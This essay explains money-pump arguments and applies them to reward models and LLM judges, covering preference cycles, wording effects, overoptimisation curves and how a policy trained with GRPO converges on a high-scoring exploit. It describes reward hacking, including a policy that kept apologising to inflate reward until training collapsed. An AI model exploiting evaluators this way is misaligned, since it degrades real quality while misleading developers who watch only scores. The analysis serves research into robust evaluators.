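# Exploitable evaluators and money pumps: what removes weaknesses in reward models, judges and classifiers

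## Money pumps, learned evaluators and five questions for each case

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent with inconsistent preferences, that leaves the agent with less than it had at the start. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue for consistency. An agent with circular preferences can lose everything it owns to a trader who keeps offering such trades, so it has a reason to make its preferences consistent. If it doesn't, agents with more consistent preferences may outlast it.

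AI developers depend on evaluators, which have a different sort of exploitable weakness. An evaluator is anything that scores or accepts outputs. In AI development it is usually a trained model, and its scores guide training, ranking or filtering. A reward model is an evaluator that has learned from human or AI judgements to give each output a number. A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs. Both measure quality imperfectly, and some outputs, called exploits, score far higher than their quality merits. The most thorough search for exploits comes from training the AI system itself (the policy), because training reinforces any high-scoring output, whatever the reason for its score. Researchers call the result reward hacking, a term that implies no intent.

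The money pump is the clearest case of the reasoning that losses from exploitation might be expected to remove the weakness that allowed it. It also shows how many conditions must hold before a loss corrects anything.

### A money pump in numbers

An agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap what it holds for something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 in cash. A trader who owns B and C makes it three offers.

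| Swap | Agent gives | Agent receives | Agent's cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (holds A) | 100 |
| 1 | A and 1 | C | 99 |
| 2 | C and 1 | B | 98 |
| 3 | B and 1 | A | 97 |

The agent now holds A again and is 3 poorer. The trader has B and C back and can start over. Because the agent wants every swap, it keeps trading until it has 1 left after 33 rounds, and it pays that for the hundredth swap.

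AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives a version with apples, pears and quinces. It also states an assumption behind the numbers above, that the agent prefers any fruit to none and that money can buy fruit. Without this assumption, losing money would not leave the agent worse off by its own standards.

For the pump to punish the agent, five things have to hold.

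1. The preferences must form a cycle. If the agent preferred A to C, it would refuse the first swap.
2. A trader must know of the cycle. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, adds that the trader must also want to use it and be able to. An agent with circular preferences about a rare mineral is safe from everyone who has none of the mineral to sell.
3. Trade must repeat. After one swap the agent has paid 1 for something it likes better, which is an ordinary purchase. The loss appears only when the circle closes.
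4. The loss must fall on the agent. Someone trading with another person's money can go round many times without feeling it.
5. The agent must be able to change, or else go broke and drop out.

The last condition involves several others. AI Impacts lists what has to happen before the prospect of loss leads an agent to change itself: the agent detects the inconsistency, the realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority, the loss moves the agent towards consistency, and the agent has the means to alter its own preferences. The third condition may not be met, because an agent that approved of every swap might conclude that losing the money was fine, since the loss is just a series of good exchanges.

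### The coherence argument and its critics

The coherence argument generalises from this example. Expected utility theory describes an agent that assigns a utility to each outcome and a probability to each state of the world, and picks the act with the highest probability-weighted sum:

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(sₐ)

Here Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief in state s, and U(sₐ) is the utility of what happens if it does a in that state. By the representation theorem, an agent behaves as if it maximised such a sum if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two prospects, and transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence requires that an agent which prefers A to B still does so when both are mixed with the same chance of a third prospect. Continuity requires that the agent will risk something worse if the chance of something better is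 high enough. The coherence argument is that an agent which breaks an axiom can be exploited, that highly capable AI systems will not be exploitable, and that such systems will therefore act like expected utility maximisers.

Bales rejects both premises. No one has built a money pump against violations of continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that pays a fixed penny to avoid a 10% risk, a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on down, which is odd behaviour but no guaranteed loss. Completeness is in dispute too. Suppose an agent has no ranking between A and B, and none between B and a slightly damaged A. It might swap A for B and then B for the damaged A. But it can protect itself with a simple rule, never to accept anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down, and following the rule goes against none of its preferences. (Bales suspects that the argument for completeness survives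 anyway when the aim is only to model behaviour.)

The most important objection for evaluators is to the second premise. An agent can be exploitable without ever being exploited, and immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation brings no benefit. Bales gives the example of company boards. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director can have consistent preferences, but the board, voting by majority, has circular ones. Boards face strong commercial pressure and still vote by majority, presumably because nobody exploits them this way or because the advantages of voting outweigh the risk. Consistency also has drawbacks. Computing expected utilities over a detailed picture of the world is intractable, and effort spent on making preferences consistent is not spent on, say, understanding the stock market, where a better-informed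 investor can take an agent's money however consistent its preferences are.

Another objection is that the conclusion is empty because any behaviour maximises some utility function. The agent in the table, for example, might value C at the first step, B at the second and A at the third. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that an outside observer's ability to find such a story does not make the agent consistent. If the agent's actual internal preferences conflict, it is inconsistent, and it or its makers have an incentive to change them. That seems right, and it turns a claim about logic into one about incentives. But Grace concedes that nobody knows how strong the incentive is. Humans still make the inconsistent choices between gambles known as the Allais paradox, after hundreds of thousands of years in which consistency might have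 benefited them.

A weaker claim still holds, close to Bales's conclusion: there is pressure towards consistency, and it is strongest in situations that an agent is likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. By the same reasoning, an inconsistency that no trader finds can last indefinitely. How strong this pressure is remains an empirical question, both for inconsistent people in real markets and for evaluators.

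### How a reward model learns, and how a policy learns from it

The standard recipe, as Nathan Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, begins with comparisons. People, or an AI system standing in for them, see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Developers then take a language model and attach a small output layer, so that it produces a single number, r, for any prompt and answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, connects the numbers to the choices:

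P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means lowering the average of this loss:

loss = −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

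The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below, which moves the weights much further. The total loss covers only the pairs in the data set, so training doesn't check the scores the model gives to answers unlike any in those pairs.

In the next stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the policy so as to raise

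expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. Lambert describes the reward as at best a proxy for the real aim, which makes over-optimisation likely, and the penalty is the most common way to limit it. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, while a small one lets it move further to increase reward.

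The policy that exactly maximises this objective gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose two answers are equally good but the reward model overrates one by 3 points, and the starting model wrote the overrated one once for every hundred times it wrote the other. With β at 1, the overrated answer's probability grows by a factor of about 20 relative to the other's, and the ratio becomes roughly 1 to 5. With β at 0.5, the factor is about 400, and the policy writes the overrated answer about four times as often as the other. The penalty slows the policy's drift towards the exploit but doesn't correct the score. Experiments have measured how true quality changes as the drift continues.

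### Errors, wording effects and cycles

A reward model of this kind cannot have circular preferences because its scores are numbers. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, so no trader can exploit the model with the loop in the table above.

The preference data behind a reward model may well be circular. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 theoretical survey of preference learning, notes that human preferences form cycles when different attributes decide different comparisons. Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce such data if and only if the log odds of the choices sum to zero around every loop. Here each comparison contributes 0.85, for a total of 2.54, so no such reward exists. Developers fit the model anyway. If each pair is compared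 equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which removes the cycle but is wrong about all three comparisons.

An evaluator can be wrong even when its preferences contain no cycle. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* observes that a scalar reward can represent a steady preference for familiar formats or concise answers, and that this preference reverses the ranking whenever the difference in format outweighs the difference in substance. Suppose answer P has a true quality of 2, answer Q has a true quality of 1, and the reward model adds 3 points for Q's tidy headings. Q then wins by 4 to 2. These preferences are consistent, but a policy trained on them will learn to write headings.

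Wording effects are errors in which the score changes although the content stays the same. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the test items of RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, in 28 ways that should not change which of two answers ranks higher. In the mathematics items, the correct solution always had its final answer in a typeset box, and the wrong one always had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one reward model's ranking accuracy from above 95% to 73%, so part of its apparent skill at mathematics came from favoring boxed answers. If one phrasing of an answer scores above a rival answer and another phrasing scores below it, the evaluator prefers each answer to the other. This is the closest a scalar reward comes to a cycle, and only someone who knows that the two phrasings mean the same thing can detect it.

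The effect can be large when a general-purpose model does the scoring. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, kept recordings of 2,390 robot attempts fixed and varied only the wording of the goal. In their leading example, "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl" received scores of 1 and 5 out of 5 for identical behaviour. When the rewording turned a description of an action into a description of the result, or the reverse, GPT-5.1 gave 30% of attempts both a failing and a passing score under different wordings. The share was 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 9% for a small reward model trained specifically on robot recordings. Each attempt had about nine wordings and one contradiction was enough to count, so these shares are higher than the rate for a single rewording,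 which reversed GPT-5.1's verdict about 10% of the time.

It also matters whether the policy controls the wording. A policy that writes its own answers can learn whichever phrasing scores highest. The robot doesn't choose how its owner describes the goal, so there the evaluator's inconsistency mostly acts as noise in training, though it still does harm. When Jeung and colleagues had evaluators pick the best of several recorded attempts, the more inconsistent evaluators picked worse ones, even when average error was similar.

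A judge that compares answers in pairs doesn't derive its preferences from a single score for each answer, so those preferences can form real cycles. Three criteria can produce a cycle just as the three directors on the board did. Answer A is the most accurate, followed by B, then C. On brevity the order is B, C, A, and on coverage it is C, A, B. A judge that favours whichever answer wins on two of the three criteria will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If a developer replaces the current version of a system whenever such a judge prefers the new one, the developer could pay for three training runs and end up back at the first version. This is nearly a literal money pump, though it involves no trader.

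Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found inconsistent triples in 4% to 8% of cases with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and in 21% to 23% with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent most often when the three competing systems were about equally good. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a data set of preferences between long answers, puts the rate at 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, measured only 0.8% to 4.1% for judges of summaries, but between a third and two thirds of the documents produced at least one cycle. Both can be true because eight summaries of a document make 56 triples, so a rate of 0.8% means about one cycle for every two documents. The number of candidates also matters for training. *Back to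 Blackwell* (2026) reports that judges frequently become intransitive once they compare enough answers to the same prompt, and that splitting the verdict into a checklist reduces the problem without removing it.

By contrast, Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found no strict cycles with six judges and two collections of school texts. They asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and treated contradictory verdicts as a tie. The remaining intransitivity was mostly of the form "A ties with B, B ties with C, but A beats C", which is reasonable if small differences add up. Much of the disagreement between the studies is probably due to whether a judge may call a tie. Brocai and Becker also tested whether inconsistency predicts bad rankings. Consistency on pairs that humans rated far apart had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. The overall rate of intransitivity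 had a weaker correlation, which was not statistically significant with only 12 data points.

Some evaluators do have the fault that a money pump exploits, but mainly among near-ties, where a wrong verdict does little harm. Being consistently wrong about answers that differ a lot is more serious, and circular trading would not reveal it. Finding that fault requires comparing the score with a better measure of quality.

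### Three levels of selection

Grace gives three ways the prospect of loss could make an agent more consistent: the agent could reform itself, the process that produces it could favour consistent agents, or consistent agents could outcompete others. Evaluators face similar pressures at three levels.

The lowest is the update to the evaluator's weights. In the money pump, the agent that makes the mistake loses the money, whereas a reward model loses nothing when it makes one. In the basic recipe, an exploit raises the policy's reward and shifts the policy towards more of the same, while the reward model's weights stay fixed. Those weights change only if someone labels the bad outputs as bad and trains the reward model again.

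At the next level up, developers choose among evaluators and repair them. The harm done by a bad evaluator can prompt them to find a better one, but they can select only on what they measure. The reward models that Wu and colleagues found so brittle were among the top performers on RewardBench, where the best score 95% or more. Brocai and Becker's evidence suggests that a low rate of intransitivity is a poor guide for choosing a judge. Developers' motive also differs from the one in the coherence argument. AI Impacts remarks that creators who reform their creations want a system that fits their own preferences, and make it more consistent only as far as that serves this aim.

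Finally, customers choose among developers. They see only the product that the evaluator helped to shape, so their choices count against a bad evaluator only if they notice bad outputs and find a rival whose outputs are better. If customers enjoy the outputs that exploit a flaw, they may favour the developer whose evaluator has it.

### Five questions

Whether exploitation removes a weakness therefore depends on how the parts of the money pump are divided among people and machines. Five questions are enough to work this out for any case.

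1. Who searches? In the pump it is a trader who knows the cycle. For an evaluator it may be a training algorithm, a rival company, a user or a paid tester, and they look in different places.
2. Who gains? The trader keeps the money and could keep quiet about the method. A tester who earns a fee for each exploit reported has the opposite incentive.
3. Who pays? The agent with the circular preferences pays for them itself. An evaluator pays nothing, so the loss lands on its developer, on users or on third parties, and the division varies from case to case.
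4. Who can repair the weakness? A repair is any change that stops an exploit from paying, such as new labels, a patched rule, a withdrawn reward signal or a replacement evaluator. The party that bears the loss may have no access to any of these.
5. How far does the repair reach? The agent in the table needs to reverse only one preference, C over A, and that pump is finished for good. Repairs to evaluators spread less predictably. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, and it also became steadier under alterations it had never trained on. On ordinary chat items the accuracy lost to those other alterations fell from 15.9 percentage points to 8.3. On reasoning items it fell only from 21.9 to 16.6.

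## Traders and inconsistent consumers in real markets

The best evidence that losses can remove an inconsistency comes from laboratory experiments on preference reversal, a common mismatch between what people choose and what they say things are worth. In the classic experiment, people consider a safer bet, which gives a large chance of a small prize, and a long shot, which gives a small chance of a large one. Many people choose the safer bet when they can have only one, yet put a higher cash value on the long shot. The opposite mismatch is rare.

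A trader can exploit someone whose valuations of two bets contradict their choice between them. Suppose someone values a safer bet at $6 and a long shot at $8, but would rather have the safer bet. The trader sells them the long shot for $8, lets them swap it for the safer bet, and then buys the safer bet back for $6. The person now has no bet and is $2 poorer.

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) put participants whose choices and valuations conflicted through a cycle of trades that lost them money, then gave them the same tasks again. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, people who lost money each time their answers conflicted quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also avoided the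 mistake with new pairs of bets.

In later experiments, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical questions where nobody could lose anything, including some about the chance of seeing a grizzly bear. Cherry and Shogren then got the same effects by explaining money pumps with made-up examples, without taking any money. So losing money may work mainly by making the mistake obvious. People mostly corrected themselves by valuing the long shot less, and as a side effect they tended to put lower values on unlikely prizes in other settings too.

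Loomes and colleagues doubt that these results explain much about everyday markets. The participants lost money within minutes of giving the answers that caused the loss. Outside the laboratory, they argue, such open pumping usually happens only in confidence tricks, and a normal market gives much weaker feedback. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, someone who values a mug at $5 might mistakenly bid $7. If the best rival bid is $6, they win but pay $1 more than the mug is worth to them. If it is $4, they win and come out $1 ahead, and if it is $8, they don't win. Only the $6 rival bid gives them a reason to lower their own, although they made the same mistake in all three cases.

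When Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets with no pumping, the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up shrank with repetition, but preference reversals persisted. Cox and Grether (1993) had earlier found, in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, that reversals became less common as auctions went on. But the prices people asked for also followed the prices they had just seen. People are less sure what a long shot is worth, so low market prices pull its valuation down the most, which looks like learning even if nobody has noticed a mistake.

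### How inconsistent ordinary shoppers are

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) calculates how much money a trader could in principle extract from people buying groceries. A household that buys one basket when another is cheaper shows that it prefers the first. If it buys the second basket at other prices, when the first is cheaper, its choices are inconsistent.

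| | Coffee | Cereal | Household buys | It pays | The other month's basket would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | $3 | $2 | 7 coffee, 5 cereal | $31 | $29 |
| Month 2 | $2 | $3 | 5 coffee, 7 cereal | $31 | $29 |

In each month the household turns down a basket that is $2 cheaper, and in the other month it buys that very basket. A trader could buy each basket at the prices that make it cheap and sell it to the household at the prices that make it dear, for a profit of $2 a basket. The money pump index is this profit as a share of what the household spent:

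index = [p₁ · (x₁ − x₂) + p₂ · (x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁ · x₁ + p₂ · x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two baskets, p₁ and p₂ are the prices in the two months, and p · x is the cost of basket x at prices p. In the example the index is 4/62, or 6.5%. For a longer loop, the numerator is the sum of the savings the household passed up at each step.

The data came from checkout scanners in four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city, which recorded the food purchases of 494 households from 1991 to 1993. Echenique and colleagues grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods and compared every pair. About 80% of the households were inconsistent at least once. The average index was about 6%, or $12.80 on a typical monthly food bill of $213. But the median inconsistent household had only two inconsistencies in 325 pairs of periods. Poorer households and smaller ones had a higher index.

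A trader wouldn't need to look for complicated loops. When Echenique and colleagues added loops of three and four periods to the pairs, they found only one more inconsistent household. The 26 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ loops, and *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: A Comment* (Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues, 2013) showed that the mean and median index are computationally hard to calculate.

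Some of the inconsistency may not be real. The prices in the data are shelf prices, and about one purchase in seven was made at a different price, mostly because of coupons. Pricing errors as large as the typical spread in coupon discounts could account for every violation in the sample. The statistical test leans towards finding shoppers rational, but even with errors a fifth of that size, it rejected rationality for only about 5% of the violations. Shoppers can also appear consistent without choosing rationally. When Echenique and colleagues simulated shoppers who divided their budgets at random, only three or four in 494 were ever inconsistent, far fewer than among the real households.

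The trader in this study is imaginary, so the index measures how much inconsistency remains when nobody is exploiting it. Most households seem to have a little. We can't tell from the index whether a real trader would have removed it.

### Why traders leave money behind

Nobody collects the $12.80 because a trader would have to track one family's purchases, store groceries from one month to the next, and persuade the family to buy from a stranger.

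Professional traders in financial markets have far better opportunities but also face obstacles. Arbitrage means buying something in one market and selling the same thing at a higher price in another. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, argue that nearly all real arbitrage needs capital and that most of it is risky, whereas textbook arbitrage needs no capital and carries no risk. They imagine identical contracts for German bonds that trade at DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt, and will make DM5,000 when the prices converge. The exchanges require a deposit of DM6,500 first. If the Frankfurt price then rises to DM250,000, the arbitrageur must find another DM5,000 at once or close the trade at a loss, even though it would have paid off in the end.

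Most arbitrageurs also manage other people's money, and their clients can see a loss but cannot tell whether the trade is still good. Shleifer and Vishny illustrate the effect with a numerical model. An asset is worth 1, but pessimistic investors would drive its price down to 0.70. Arbitrageurs spend their whole fund of 0.20 on it, which holds the price at 0.90. The pessimism then deepens, and without arbitrage the price would fall to 0.60. With the full 0.20, arbitrageurs could keep it at 0.80. But they have lost money on their holdings, and their clients withdraw more. That leaves them only 0.16, so the price falls to 0.76. They now own less of the asset than before, although it is a better bargain. In this model, arbitrageurs have the least money to correct the mispricing when it is worst.

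Even successful arbitrage corrects only the price. The pessimists may lose money by selling at a bad moment, but they don't know they are trading with an arbitrageur and may not connect the loss with their own mistake.

### Foresight and walking away

A money pump also needs an agent that keeps accepting trades. The agent from the previous section, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, went broke because it judged each swap on its own. Suppose instead that it knows from the start which three offers are coming. It can work out that if it holds B, it will pay to get A back. So when the trader offers B for C, the agent is choosing between keeping C and ending up with A, and it refuses because it prefers C. The pump stops after one swap, even though the agent's preferences are still circular.

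Cubitt and Sugden (2001) prove more generally, in *On money pumps*, that behaviour satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions can still be invulnerable to money pumps. Such behaviour can also satisfy what they call maximal opportunism, roughly a readiness to take the gains on offer, so an agent can avoid being pumped without refusing to trade. Deriving consistent preferences requires two further conditions besides maximal opportunism, so the threat of being pumped is not enough by itself to force an agent to have them. However, the book *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that foresight blocks the standard pump but offers other versions that work against agents who look ahead.

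A common objection to money pump arguments is that even a victim who can't see ahead will soon notice losing money on a round trip and stop dealing with the trader. This is plausible, and Loomes and colleagues suggest that people avoid confidence tricks in much the same way. They follow simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail, which don't require consistent preferences. But walking away avoids the loss without removing the inconsistency, so the next trader can still exploit it.

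The usual reply is that many traders could each take a little. If the agent drops every trader after one round, it loses only 3 to each, but 33 traders would reduce its 100 in cash to 1. It might protect itself by watching its total wealth instead of judging each trader separately. That would be harder if the losses were small and years apart, since they would look much like ordinary spending.

The reply works only if finding the cycle costs each trader less than the 3 it brings in, and if the traders don't undercut one another. If two of them know about the cycle and one charges 1 for a swap, the other can offer the same swap for 0.50, and the fee will keep falling until it barely covers the cost of trading. Many traders are more dangerous than one if they take turns, but not if they compete for the same customer.

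### Competition protects consumers without correcting them

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that competition has this effect for consumers whose preferences change over time. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, works through an example. A consumer has 3 units to consume on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3. On day 1 she evaluates a plan by

ln(day 1) + ½ × [ln(day 2) + ln(day 3)]

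and on day 2 by

ln(day 2) + ½ × ln(day 3)

So on day 1 she cares equally about days 2 and 3, but once day 2 arrives she cares twice as much about it as about day 3. She doesn't expect this change.

| Consumption on days 1, 2 and 3 | One trader with no rivals | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

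On day 1 the consumer wants to even out what she has on the two later days, and a trader with no rivals can charge her for doing it. On day 2 she pays again to undo most of the change. She ends up with less on every day than she started with, and has lost about 0.33 of her 6 units. If traders compete, they have to offer her one unit for one unit, so she trades twice and finishes where she began.

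*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* points out that the theorem requires time-separable preferences, in which the value of a plan is the sum of separate values for each period. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover an agent with circular tastes. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, found that money pumps become plausible again when trading is costly, but only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour, as this consumer does.

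The market has not corrected the consumer in the right-hand column or given her any reason to change, so she is as inconsistent as before. Seeing nobody lose money this way therefore doesn't show that people are consistent, as Laibson and Yariv say of their own result. She can also do badly without anyone pumping her. If she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, free trade at fair prices again leads her to 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, but the outcome is worse by the standards she holds on each of the three days.

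### Hidden charges that no rival exposes

Competition can drive down only the prices that customers compare. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) studies charges that customers overlook when they choose a seller. Overlooking a charge is a simpler mistake than having circular preferences, but it also costs people money. One might expect a rival to win customers by pointing out the charge.

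In their example, a hotel room costs $100 to provide. Guests who don't think about extras, such as parking and room service, end up paying $20 for them, and the extras cost the hotel nothing. Competition forces the hotel to return this profit through the room price, so it advertises rooms at $80. A rival now offers rooms at $100 with free extras and tells everyone about the first hotel's charges. The guests understand but stay with the first hotel, because they can take the $80 room and avoid the extras by bringing a phone or taking a taxi, which takes $10 worth of trouble. Their total is $90, compared with $100 at the rival. The rival's campaign therefore brings in no guests, so it has no reason to run one.

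If the hotel breaks even, its room price is $100 minus $20 times the share of guests who are unaware of the charges.

| Unaware guests | Room price | Unaware guests pay | Aware guests pay, counting their trouble | Does a rival at $100 attract aware guests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $100 | $90 | No |
| 60% | $88 | $108 | $98 | No |
| 40% | $92 | $112 | $102 | Yes |

The turning point is an unaware share of 50%, which is the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price. Above it, unaware guests subsidise aware ones enough that a guest who learns about the charges wants to stay. Educating customers therefore makes them less profitable without bringing them to the firm that educated them, a problem Gabaix and Laibson call the curse of debiasing. Adding more hotels or making advertising free doesn't solve it. Below the turning point, the subsidy is too small to make up for the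 trouble of avoiding the extras, so hotels do better by disclosing the charges. They then charge $90 for the room and $10 for the extras, and everyone pays $100.

Printers seem to fit this pattern. Laibson describes a $30 inkjet printer that would use $2,400 of ink over four years at 500 pages a month. In a survey that Gabaix and Laibson cite, only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer.

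Auctions give a more direct test, because attentive bidders should lower their bids by a dollar for every dollar of shipping, leaving the seller's total revenue unchanged. Laibson reports the results of 76 iPod auctions by Brown, Hossain and Morgan. When the shipping fee appeared only at checkout, an extra dollar of shipping raised the seller's revenue by $1.13. When the fee appeared at the top of the auction page, the gain was $0.66, so making it visible reduced the mistake by less than half.

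Customers learn from charges they pay repeatedly. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study of banks by Agarwal and colleagues in which people paid less in add-on fees the longer they had been customers. A bank customer who keeps paying a penalty for a low balance is much like Chu and Chu's participants. The loss is visible and repeated, and it falls on the person who can prevent the next one by acting differently. Markets seem to correct mistakes under these conditions, but only one customer at a time. The fees can survive because new customers arrive, old ones forget, and banks invent charges that nobody has learned to avoid yet.

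## A policy trained against a fixed reward model

A frozen reward model gets no feedback from its mistakes, unlike a bank customer who keeps paying the same penalty. When a policy exploits the reward model, the policy's score goes up, and the harm shows up only in the quality of the outputs, which training doesn't measure.

### How an exploit spreads

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common training algorithm. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, 2026). An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

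Suppose the policy writes eight answers at a time. An ordinary answer scores 1 and has a true quality of 1. An exploit scores 4 and has a true quality of 0.

| Exploits among the eight answers | Average score | Average true quality | Advantage of an exploit | Advantage of an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 0.88 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.75 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
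| 4 | 2.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 3.63 | 0.13 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0 | |

In the top row all the scores are equal, so nothing changes until the policy writes the exploit. The starting policy's habits therefore affect which flaw turns up first. When a single exploit appears, it gets a large positive advantage and the seven better answers get negative ones. The update makes the exploit more common, so it appears more often in later groups and training reinforces it again. In the bottom row the scores are equal again and learning stops, with the score at its maximum and true quality at zero, so a developer who watched only the score would think the run had gone well.

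The reward model gives the exploit a 4 every time, because training the policy doesn't change the reward model's weights. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept apologising to get the inflated rewards until training collapsed.

### Quality rises, then falls

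Tracking true quality during training is expensive because people have to judge the outputs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

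They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, as in the loop above. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights alone, but the selected answers have a different distribution from the policy's ordinary ones, and a formula gives the distance between the two:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

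If d is the square root of this KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n follows the curve

true quality = d(a − bd)

where the starting policy's quality counts as zero. The coefficient a is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and b controls how quickly the gain turns into a loss. The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.3, which are illustrative values and not estimates from the experiment.

| n | KL | d | True quality |
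|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Quality peaks at d = a/(2b), which here means about 43 answers. Past roughly 180,000 answers, the selected one would be worse on average than an answer picked at random. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and its predictions then held up to 60,000.

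The curve for reinforcement learning is d(a − b ln d), with different coefficients. It also rises and then falls, but reinforcement learning takes far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same change in quality, so a given KL doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

Random error in the proxy could not produce the fall by itself. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then selecting for high scores partly selects for noise. Each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of true quality on average, but quality still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to a different kind of error, which grows as the outputs become less like the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep rewarding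 length well after extra length has stopped helping.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so quality fell more slowly. Training the proxy on more data also helped. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy any faster. The gold model is also a reward model, so the experiment does not measure any difference between its scores and what people want.

### Why accuracy tests miss exploits

Developers usually choose a reward model by checking how often it agrees with human judgements on a test set. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives the top score to 1 bad output in every 10,000 outputs and is right about the rest. A test on 1,000 outputs will miss the mistake about 90% of the time. If the test includes one such output, the measured accuracy will still be 99.9%.

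The chance that N outputs include at least one such error is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N

A developer who used the evaluator to pick the best of 10,000 answers would get a bad answer on about 63% of prompts, even though the evaluator is 99.99% accurate. One mistake barely affects the measured accuracy, which is an average over all the outputs, but it is enough to make the selected answer bad, because selection keeps only the output with the highest score.

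The direction of the error matters too. Another evaluator might also be wrong about 1 output in 10,000, but its error is to give a good output a low score. A policy can't gain anything from that mistake. Choosing evaluators by accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two, because their accuracy is the same.

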